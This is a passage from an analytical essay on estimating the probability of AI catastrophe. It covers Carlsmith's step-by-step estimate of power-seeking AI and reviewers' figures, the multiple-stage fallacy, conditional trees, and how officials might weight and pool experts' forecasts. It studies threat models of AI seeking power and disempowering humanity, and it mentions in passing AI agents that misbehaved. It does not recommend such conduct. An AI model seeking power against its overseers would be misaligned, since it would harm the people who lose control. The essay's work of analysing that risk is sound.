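Everyone would give a new p(doom) a few days later and again after six months. Random assignment should give the four groups similar levels of worry at the start, so self-selection couldn't explain a difference between them at the end. If people who read only the arguments moved further than those who read about something unrelated, the arguments would have caused the difference. A shift among people who saw only the figures would show social influence. If none of the groups changed much, self-selection would be the most likely explanation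 for the link that Grace and colleagues found.

To test self-selection directly, the researchers could then offer everyone further reading on AI risk and record who read it. If people who started with a higher p(doom) read more, then worry leads people to think about the risk. A random half of each group should also skip the first question about p(doom), in case answering it creates a belief.

The choice of reading would matter a great deal, given how much the counterarguments changed the results of AI Impacts' polls. People who believe in the risk and people who don't should each choose the material for their own side, and half of the participants should read the sceptics first. If both halves ended up with similar figures, that would suggest they were weighing the arguments and not just agreeing with the last thing they read.

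Even then, the experiment would show only that arguments change people's probabilities, not that they make them more accurate. Participants could also forecast AI developments over the next year or two, to test whether the reading improved those forecasts. But in the persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to views on long-term risk, so an improvement would be only weak evidence that the reading had made their p(doom) more accurate.

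The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what happened when the panel was asked the same question again after nine months. Participants predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, but one point is the distance between credit cards and electricity, so even these forecasts could have changed substantially. The share of experts who considered an impact like electricity's the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Some of them may have learned from nine months of AI progress and others may have followed their colleagues, but the institute can't tell which without random assignment.

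## Published step-by-step estimates of AI catastrophe

Surveys record people's answers but rarely how they reached them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". A few people have published their reasoning as a list of steps, with a probability for each and the arithmetic that combines them.

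These estimates are useful because a reader can see how one person arrived at a figure and where it might have gone wrong, but the reader can't tell from that whether the figure is right.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known example comes from Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates how likely it is that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe before 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's long-term future could be. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

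| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at work such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making a version that won't seek power is much harder than making a dangerous one that still looks worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems go after power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
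| Nearly everyone loses power to AI for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put much more thought into some of these numbers than others. He argues at length about why AI might seek power and whether people could stop it. But the 65% for the first step comes from his forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and he admits he hadn't thought very much about the last step.

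The total is also very sensitive to small changes in the steps. Six steps at 0.7 each give about 12%, six at 0.8 give 26%, and six at 0.9 give 53%. Few people could explain why a step should get 0.9 rather than 0.8, yet changing all six from 0.8 to 0.9 roughly doubles the total. Carlsmith's total would have been 1.8% if he had put each of his first five steps ten percentage points lower, and 12% if he had put them ten points higher.

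Carlsmith wrote that readers should hold his numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the steps, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. This resembles Norby's picture of people building a credence from whatever they happen to recall, even though Carlsmith had just written a long report on the question. He published the numbers anyway because he thought they would communicate his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier for people to disagree with him.

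In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives a new total but no new probabilities for the steps, so readers can't tell which of his judgments changed.

The original numbers are out of date, but they are easy to update because the estimate is split into steps. A reader who thinks the first two steps have effectively happened by 2026 can set both to 100%, and Carlsmith's remaining numbers then give about 10%. Those remaining numbers may no longer be right, because he chose them for AI that might arrive at any time up to 2070. If it arrives decades before then, people will have had less time to learn how to control it.

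### What reviewers did with the same steps

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects responses from people Open Philanthropy asked to review the report, including an academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team. The twelve reviewers' overall probabilities of catastrophe ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half were 2% or less. The lowest figure is mainly the result of that reviewer giving a 0.1% chance that safe AI would be much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that trillion-dollar damage would lead to people losing power altogether.

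Superforecasters later reviewed the report too, first alone and then as a team. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) gives their median answers. The table compares these with Carlsmith's own answers and those of three invited reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
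|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is possible | 65% | 25% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| Reasons to build it | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Safety is much harder | 40% | 40% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| People lose power | 40% | 20% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the steps | 5% | 0.5% | 30% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 0.5% | 30% | 65% | 1% |

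Step-by-step estimates show where people disagree, which an overall figure would hide. Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the chance of AI doing a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. His numbers imply 14% and theirs about 10%. They disagree about what happens next, and partly about values. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent loss of power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, a question Carlsmith regards as more about ethics than forecasting. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their answers from 0.2% to 0.5%.

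Several reviewers also gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for some of the steps. Aschenbrenner matched him on three in a row, and four of the twelve reviewers gave the same 80% for the step about reasons to build such AI. They may have agreed with him after careful thought, or they may have had no figure of their own and seen no reason to change his. Treating their matching answers as independent support for those steps probably counts Carlsmith's estimates more than once.

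The superforecasters' overall 1% is five times the product of their median answers, but that doesn't prove anyone was inconsistent. Suppose three forecasters give two steps probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.2 and 0.2. The median for each step is 0.2, and multiplying the medians gives 0.04. But the forecasters' own products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, with a median of 0.16. Testing whether people's products match their overall judgments requires comparing the two for each person. The superforecasters' survey included a question about whether each person's product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

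Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat after seeing theirs. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He conceded that he had to lower it a little, because he would have become more confident if they had given higher numbers than his.

### The multiple-stage objection

Kokotajlo was one of the reviewers who suspected that splitting the estimate into steps had itself lowered the overall probability. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this problem in 2016. His essay *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* criticised the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump would have to get through and given him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's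 numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, while the chance on prediction markets was 74%.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate probabilities in stages tend to make three mistakes. When they estimate a later stage, they don't adjust enough for the earlier ones having happened. For example, a Trump who had won most of the early contests would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. They also forget that the outcome may be reachable without going through every stage. And they avoid probabilities near 100%, so a sceptic can lower the final estimate by listing more stages.

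The mistake about earlier stages also appears in the example of the three safeguards, where ignoring what each failure reveals gave 12.5% instead of 26%. *The multi-stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that what earlier stages reveal might also explain why people often fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain, which looks like a basic error. A burglar who has opened nine locks is probably good at opening locks, so it isn't foolish to give him a good chance of opening the tenth.

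Silver's case is weaker evidence than it looks. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable in advance. Silver could have kept his 2% estimate by giving Trump about a 40% chance at each of the first four stages and 86% at each of the last two. Traders had also seen months of other news by then, so the markets' 74% wasn't simply a response to Trump passing the first four stages.

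Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. That is a reasonable demand, and one election doesn't meet it. But a commenter pointed out that it is hard to fully account for earlier steps having gone well. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step.

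Carlsmith listed similar dangers himself. He raised his 5% estimate by a percentage point or two to account for catastrophes that skip one of his steps, such as one caused by a system that seeks power without meeting his definition of advanced AI. He also noted that a shorter argument, or a direct estimate, can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many.

To check for bias, he redid the calculation with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He then reworded the argument so that each step described things going well. Neither check is very strong. He says he was used to thinking in six steps by then, and in the reworded six-step version every probability is exactly 100% minus the original. Because he had set out to keep his probabilities consistent, the rewording could show little about whether a more hopeful description would have changed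 them.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objects that the steps describe how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and suspects that Carlsmith's framing lowers everyone's estimates. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, from the reviewer who gave more than 77%, also calls 5% much too low. On this view, many things must go right for people to survive. If there are six and each has an 80% chance, the probability of survival is only 26%.

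The arithmetic can therefore favour either side, depending on which outcome a person breaks into steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing many separate routes to an event can make it seem too likely. Someone who thinks of ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 2% chance gets a total of 18%. If she can't tell 2% from 5%, she might just as easily have given each route 5% and got 40%.

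A long chain is some reason to suspect that the total is too low, but not a reason to correct it by any particular amount. It would be more useful to go back to each step and ask what the world would be like if the earlier ones had happened. For example, the superforecasters' 5% for people losing power has to apply to a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, despite whatever people did to prevent it.

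### Whether the calculation changed anyone's mind

A person who multiplies the probabilities of several steps may be forming her first estimate or correcting one she already had. She may also adjust the steps until they produce the figure she wanted. The published result looks the same in all three cases, so readers need other evidence to tell which one happened.

Kaufman's account of his cryonics estimate is a fairly clear case of correction. Two friends had mostly persuaded him that cryonics was promising, but he became far more sceptical after trying a Fermi estimate. However, he also says he was trying to work out why cryonics still seemed unlikely to him, so the calculation may have strengthened a doubt he already had.

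The clearest signs of adjustment come from a pair of forum posts. In June 2025, a writer who had got his p(doom) "mostly through vibes" assessed eleven claims, each a reason not to expect doom if true, such as that AI won't surpass humans soon or that people will find a way to control it. His answers implied a 31% chance of doom by 2040. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed unworried too. The result was 2.76%, within the range of 1% to 5% he had believed before starting.

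He pointed out the coincidence himself and said he hadn't been aiming for it. But in a follow-up, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he recalls that the unadjusted figure had "seemed far too high". (He now gives it as 37.5%, which makes the adjusted figure 3.38%.) A commenter on the original post had guessed that he might have picked different multipliers if his analysis had reached a different result. He had also called the multipliers "Bayes factors", which should multiply the odds, not the probability. Applying them to the odds would have turned 37.5% into about 5%.

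A year later his answers to the eleven claims gave 42.22%, not much higher than before. With the old multipliers, that would have become 3.8%. Instead he dropped two of the three adjustments and gave the superforecasters a weight of 60%, taking their median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Almost all of the rise therefore came from his decision to trust his own steps more. He calls the 60% largely arbitrary and notes that he could have adjusted on a logarithmic scale. Averaging log-odds with the same weights would have given about 5%.

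Arguably, the calculation led him to correct his opinion a year later. He had first explained away a result that surprised him, then came to think his reasons for doing so were bad. But during that year AI agents had also misbehaved and company heads had warned of disaster. He may have become more worried in general and then found that his old adjustments no longer felt right. The two posts don't show whether the general worry or the doubts about his reasons came first.

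Adjusting the product of the step probabilities towards an earlier opinion can be reasonable, because that opinion may rest on evidence that the steps leave out. Other people's forecasts are evidence too. An adjustment is more suspect when someone chooses its size after seeing the product it is meant to correct.

Kokotajlo gave an overall probability of 65%, although the probabilities he gave for the steps multiply to 44%, so he can't have tuned them to reproduce his overall view. He may have had good reason not to adopt the product, since he thought that such chains give totals that are too low. Several others, including Lifland and Aschenbrenner, gave the rounded product as their overall probability. They may have formed a new credence by multiplying, or just reported the result of the exercise they had agreed to do.

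It is also unclear whether Carlsmith already had an estimate in mind before he filled in the steps. He calls his numbers an initial attempt to quantify the risk, which suggests a new figure, but he had been worried about AI for some time, as had most of the people he discussed it with. It would help to know what he would have said the day before. Forecasters can help readers judge this by writing down a direct estimate first, keeping the first product of the step probabilities unedited, and explaining each later change.

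### Estimates that vary from day to day

In a 2023 post on his views about "doom", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead divided bad outcomes into kinds and added up their probabilities. He gave AI takeover a 22% probability, with 15 points for AI that people build and 7 for smarter AI that those systems build. He gave another 9% to most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, soon after powerful AI arrives. Other ways of going irreversibly wrong added 15 points, for a total of 46%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows how these probabilities fit together.

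An error in one estimate matters less in a sum like this than in a product. If Christiano's 7% should have been 14%, his total rises from 46% to 53%. If Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of safety should have been 80%, his total doubles. But a forecaster who is too pessimistic or too optimistic about every item will still get a total that is too high or too low.

Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. This is occasion noise, and he was subject to it even after working on the problem for years. He asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that only the 15% had much to do with his day job. One reader sensibly suggested that he report his average over many days. Christiano was more accurate about how much he knew than the forum writer who gave 17.42%, since those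 two decimal places came from arithmetic and don't show that the estimate was that precise.

An entry in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk focused on this uncertainty. It replaced single probabilities for steps like Carlsmith's with the full range of answers people had given, and combined them into many synthetic forecasts. About a third of these put the risk below 1%, while 7.6% put it above 35%. The headline figure was 1.6%, from a kind of average that gives little weight to the few high results, while the ordinary average was 9.65%.

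Suppose that each of six steps toward catastrophe has a true probability of either 30% or 90%, decided by a separate fair coin flip. About two-thirds of the possible combinations give a total probability of 2% or less, so it is true that the risk is probably tiny. But the average over all combinations is 4.7%, because a few of them give a much higher risk, and someone betting on the outcome should use that average. A critic of the contest entry made essentially this argument. The writer replied that the whole distribution matters more than any single summary. That may be right for someone choosing between research projects, but a person answering a survey question still needs one number.

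### Trees in place of chains

McCaslin and colleagues' conditional trees show an expert's reasoning without requiring her to derive her probability of extinction from it. They began each interview by asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts' average was 17%. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change the expert's probability. One such event was that, by 2050, developers would have to spend more than $5 million to disable an AI that had been gathering power.

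Because the overall figure comes first, nobody can mistake it for the result of the exercise. The tree can also expose contradictions. Suppose an expert puts the overall probability at 17%, gives an event in the tree a 25% chance, and says she would raise her estimate to 35% if it happened. To be consistent, she should lower it to 11% if the event doesn't happen, since 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 11% = 17%. If she says she would stay at 17%, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

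Eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each question from the interviews would change their view of extinction. By this measure, the questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Experts tended to care most about whether researchers had managed to align AI, while superforecasters tended to care most about concrete harm. But the superforecasters gave their probabilities very quickly. All the experts were also highly concerned about AI, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the differences between the groups may have little to do with expertise.

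More recent projects let readers fill in a tree themselves. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents a 2026 website where people can enter a probability for each route to disaster and see how much each one affects their total. Building such a tree is hard. A participant in the same project recalls in *Are we locked into p(doom)* that one branch of a shared draft had a dozen sub-questions about what AI models can do, while another had only two about the outside world. The answers to those two were arguably certain already, so giving them probabilities was almost meaningless.

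A tree records how a forecaster expects to change her mind, which may differ from how she does change it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that once their questions begin to resolve in 2030, further research could check whether forecasters have changed their estimates as much as they said they would.

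## Weighting experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe in averages and in policy

An official who wants one figure from several experts should give less weight to answers he expects to be further from what the evidence supports. Whether an expert formed her answer years ago or a minute ago matters only if it helps him estimate that distance.

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) sets out a statistical method in which an investigator treats a person's stated probability as an imperfect measurement. He considers how well she judges such events and how accurately she puts her judgments into numbers, then works out his own probability.

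An investigator who hears a forecaster's probability needn't settle on one close to it. If a weather forecaster says 60% before every rainy day and 40% before every dry one, anyone who knows this can be sure of rain on hearing "60%". In a less extreme case, an investigator who starts at 50% hears a forecaster say 82% and moves to 92%, because this forecaster tends to be too cautious. If a second forecaster with the same habits but separate evidence also said 82%, he should move to about 99%. Averaging the two forecasts would give only 82%.

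Experts on AI catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments, so it would be a mistake to treat each expert's probability as separate evidence. Averaging the probabilities is more sensible, and an official who does this has to choose how much weight to give each one.

### A worked example

The calculation is easiest with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale 50% is 0, 20% is −1.386 and 2% is −3.892. Suppose that each expert's stated log-odds equal the value the evidence supports plus an error, that different experts' errors are independent, and that the official has no opinion of his own. The most accurate average then gives each expert a weight proportional to

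1 / (persistent error variance + occasion noise variance).

An expert's persistent error is a fixed amount that the official doesn't know. Its variance describes how much such errors differ among similar experts.

Anna has a standing credence of 20%. Ben had no figure until the official asked, and then said 2%. Both have a persistent error variance of 1.0, but Anna's occasion noise has a variance of 0.1 and Ben's has a variance of 0.9. Anna's weight is proportional to 1/1.1 and Ben's to 1/1.9, which gives them 0.633 and 0.367 of the total. The pooled log-odds are

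0.633 × (−1.386) + 0.367 × (−3.892) = −2.306,

or about 9.1%. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Anna's weight | Ben's weight | Pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.7% |
| Ben's answer is noisier | 0.63 | 0.37 | 9.1% |
| The same, but Ben answers four times and still averages 2% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 7.1% |
| Ben answers once, and Anna's persistent variance is 2.0 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 6.3% |
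| Ben answers once, and both persistent variances are 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 7.0% |

Ben's new figure deserves less weight than Anna's if it is noisier and they are otherwise equally good judges. The difference is small if both have persistent errors much larger than their occasion noise. But if Anna's persistent error variance is twice Ben's, his figure gets slightly more weight, even though he formed it on the spot.

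The official also has to decide what to average. The mean of 20% and 2% is 11%, while averaging the log-odds with equal weights gives 6.7%. That difference is bigger than the effect of discounting Ben. But an answer of 0% is minus infinity in log-odds, so it would pull the whole average down to 0%. The official would have to replace zeros with some small number, and his choice could change the average a lot, a problem he could avoid by using a median.

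Asking Ben four times helps only to the extent that the noise differs each time. Lindley and colleagues warn that people remember their earlier thoughts and answers, so repeated answers aren't independent. If the noise in any two of Ben's answers had a correlation of 0.6, four answers would raise his weight only to 0.40.

It may be better to ask about the same event in a different way. In one of their examples, someone gives a 70% chance of an energy crisis within ten years. She also gives a 50% chance if new solar technology arrives and 80% if it doesn't. She thinks the technology has a 50% chance of arriving, so these answers imply a 65% chance of a crisis. If her errors are independent and she is right about the technology's chance of arriving, the best combination of 70% and 65% is 67%, which has a third of the error variance of her direct answer. The gain is smaller if she thought of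 the same considerations each time, as she probably did.

### Errors that experts share

Anna and Ben may have read the same misleading papers. Suppose that 0.8 of each person's persistent variance comes from shared errors, which move both answers by the same amount. No choice of weights can remove these errors, so the weights should depend on the variance that Anna and Ben don't share, which is 0.3 for Anna and 1.1 for Ben. Anna's weight rises to 0.79 and the pooled figure rises to about 13%.

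The shared errors strengthen the case for discounting Ben, but they also make the average less useful. If the errors were independent, pooling the two answers would give an error variance of 0.70, well below Anna's own 1.1. The shared errors raise it to 1.04, so the official gains very little by consulting Ben.

Adding more experts doesn't remove the errors they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985) show in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors of *n* equally good experts have a correlation of *r*, those experts are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. A thousand experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent experts.

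Occasion noise averages out in a large survey. If each of a thousand respondents has a noise variance of 0.9, the noise adds only 0.0009 to the variance of their average. So a pollster with a survey that large can't justify discounting answers formed on the spot just because they are noisy. The pollster needs a reason to think that people without a standing credence tend to err in the same direction, and by more than people who have one.

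### Where the weights could come from

Anna's and Ben's variances are invented, and nobody can measure persistent error about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. An official has to use something else to judge who is likely to be right.

Equal weights are the simplest choice and have a fairly good record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median of the persuasion tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters on the short-term questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as more elaborate ones, or only slightly worse. But equal weights let any group dominate the average if enough of its members answer.

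Roger Cooke's method of weighting experts by their answers to test questions has the best evidence in its favour. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and found that the real experts differed from each other far more than the shuffled ones, so some experts' better performance reflects skill rather than luck.

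*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis (2022)* criticises an earlier test, in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, for judging the weights on the same questions that had set them and by the same scoring formula. The 2020 test uses separate questions but a similar score. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) applied a different score to 45 studies and found that a Bayesian way of combining experts was almost certainly better than equal weights on average, though perhaps no better than Cooke's method. So it seems possible to improve on equal weights when experts can take a relevant test.

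Performance weights can also concentrate too heavily on a few experts. In simulations with eight experts and 20 test questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that performance weights tuned for the best possible score gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts. On new questions, these tuned weights did little or no better than equal weights, while the untuned ones clearly did better.

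Most of this research is about quantities, for which experts give a range of values. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that nobody should average experts' single best guesses, because a few extreme ones can ruin the result. This is less of a problem for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but it can still arise when experts answer in the form "1 in X" and the values of X are averaged. If two experts say 1 in 10 and a third says 1 in 10 million, averaging the probabilities gives 6.7%, while averaging the values of X gives about 1 in 3.3 million.

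It is hard to find a relevant test of how well people forecast AI catastrophe. In the persuasion tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no relation to their long-term views. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that an ordinary track record is weak evidence of how well someone handles rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except that they give 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each forecaster would have to make around 100 million forecasts before we could be confident that the first would score better.

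Their conclusion that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events holds only because so few of their questions are about rare events. If someone gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent events and is right, about three of them should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. If the real probability of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. A test made up entirely of rare events could therefore reveal her habit quite quickly, though it wouldn't show whether she has the same habit when she thinks about AI.

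An official could instead reward coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability. He can check this without waiting for any outcome. Lindley and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain today at 40% and the chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today at 80%, but puts the chance of rain on both days at 20% when it should be 32%. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) discusses how to move such figures to the nearest coherent set and how to merge several experts' forecasts into a coherent one.

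If someone's figures are incoherent, at least one of them is wrong, but bad figures can easily be coherent. An expert who multiplies six careless guesses and reports the product is coherent. If she adds that her direct estimate is three times higher, she becomes incoherent, but she has told the official more. If the official gave coherent people extra weight, experts would soon learn to keep quiet about their doubts.

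Weighting probabilities by their stability has a similar weakness. Lindley and colleagues connect a probability's precision with how little it changes on further reflection, so asking twice is a reasonable way to measure noise. But the man who has repeated "ten percent" since a conference dinner will give the same answer both times, so his measured noise is zero. If the official treated noise as the only source of error, he would give that answer infinite weight.

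Giving more weight to people who have thought more about AI risk may favor worried people as well as knowledgeable ones, and it relies on their own reports of how much they have thought. Reputation is no better a guide, since Cooke writes in Resources that experts' forecasting performance doesn't correlate with citations or status.

The official may also favour people who agree with him. Lindley and colleagues report the statistician Simon French's suggestion that an investigator's opinion of a person's judgment might depend on the investigator's own view of the event. An official who thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely may take an answer of 20% as proof of poor judgment and give it little weight. The weighted average would then seem to confirm his view.

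Equal weights are probably the best default for experts who have taken no relevant test. An official who has a good reason to weight the experts unequally can publish both averages, so that readers can see how much the weights change the result.

### Whose answers go into the average

Discounting new opinions has a limited effect on the existing survey results. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, even excluding everyone who had not thought a lot about the subject would raise the median only from 5% to 9%.

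Choosing a different group can have a much larger effect. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical participants, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

| Groups compared | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio of the odds |
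|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who had thought little and those who had thought a lot | 5% | 9% | 1.9 |
| Superforecasters and AI experts in the persuasion tournament | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Sceptical and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |

The organisers of the collaboration chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups is larger than a random sample would show. But an official assembling a panel also has to choose whom to ask. It sounds reasonable to pick either people who have studied AI risk for years or people with good forecasting records. The first choice would probably produce a panel like the concerned group, and the second a panel like the sceptical one.

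Even people in a clearly defined group disagree widely. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave 0.25% or less for extinction by 2100, and another quarter gave 12% or more. They trust the superforecasters more, because earlier research found that trained forecasters predict better than specialists. In this tournament, however, the experts did about as well as the superforecasters on the short-term questions, and better on AI progress.

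An official could give each group half the weight, but would still have to choose whether to average the probabilities or their log-odds. The mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%. Neither figure is close to the typical belief in either of the collaboration's two camps. Quoting either one alone also hides the most important thing the official has learned, that informed people disagree by a factor of more than a hundred.

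### Whether governments should use these figures

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, or to companies using the forecasts. But they think a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, especially when the restriction hurts some people more than others. If it bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, it has to convince the people who would have benefited that the sacrifice is worthwhile.

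They compare p(doom) with figures that governments and insurers can explain. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Scientists estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact by observing thousands of small impacts and using physics to extrapolate to larger ones. For AI catastrophe there are no similar past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. Averaging their estimates doesn't help much if the forecasters share biases.

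Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that those biases mostly push the figures up. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't discuss reasons for underestimation, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense for a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that such policies should also do some good if the risk is high. That seems right, because an official who requires a policy to be worthwhile when the risk is negligible, but doesn't ask whether it would be enough if the risk were 20%, is in practice acting on the low estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development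 would probably increase the risk. This too is a judgment about an unprecedented event, and they hadn't yet given their reasons for it.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, replies in the FAQ from AI Impacts that governments have to guess anyway, because deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully means betting on how large its benefits and harms will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. The survey also disproved a common claim that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction.

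Governments are already making decisions that depend on the risk of harm from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. An order like that implies some view of how likely and how serious the harm would be, even if no one writes down a number.

Grace disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it may seem. She says that the survey's forecasts are rough and that urgent further analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their reasoning so that policymakers can judge whether it is good enough. They differ over surveys that report only numbers, which Grace would treat as weak evidence and Narayanan and Kapoor would have policymakers ignore. If it is right to treat stated figures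 as data, Grace's position is stronger, because weak evidence should have a small effect rather than none. But the legal or moral standard for restricting people may require more than weak evidence.

Yudkowsky also objects to p(doom), though he thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone. In 2008 he was already advising against turning vague impressions into numbers that look like probabilities. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, because the answer shows how they think the danger works. His critics reply that policies reduce risk by degrees, that several partial measures might be needed, and that the answer depends on the same disputed view of AI as p(doom) does.

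A rough figure can still reveal a disagreement that vaguer language would hide. In a debate on AI policy, the physicist Max Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball put his below 0.1%. Both could have said that they "take the risk seriously", but two people that far apart will probably disagree about regulation even if they agree about everything else. On the other hand, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing her 15% as optimistic.

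### Ranges, conditions and reasons

An official doesn't always need a precise probability. Suppose he values the harm of a catastrophe at 10,000 units, and a safety rule would cost 40 units and remove a tenth of the risk. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 4%, since 0.1 × 4% × 10,000 = 40. Every pooled figure for Anna and Ben, from 6.3% to 13%, is above 4%, so he doesn't need to settle how much to discount Ben's answer.

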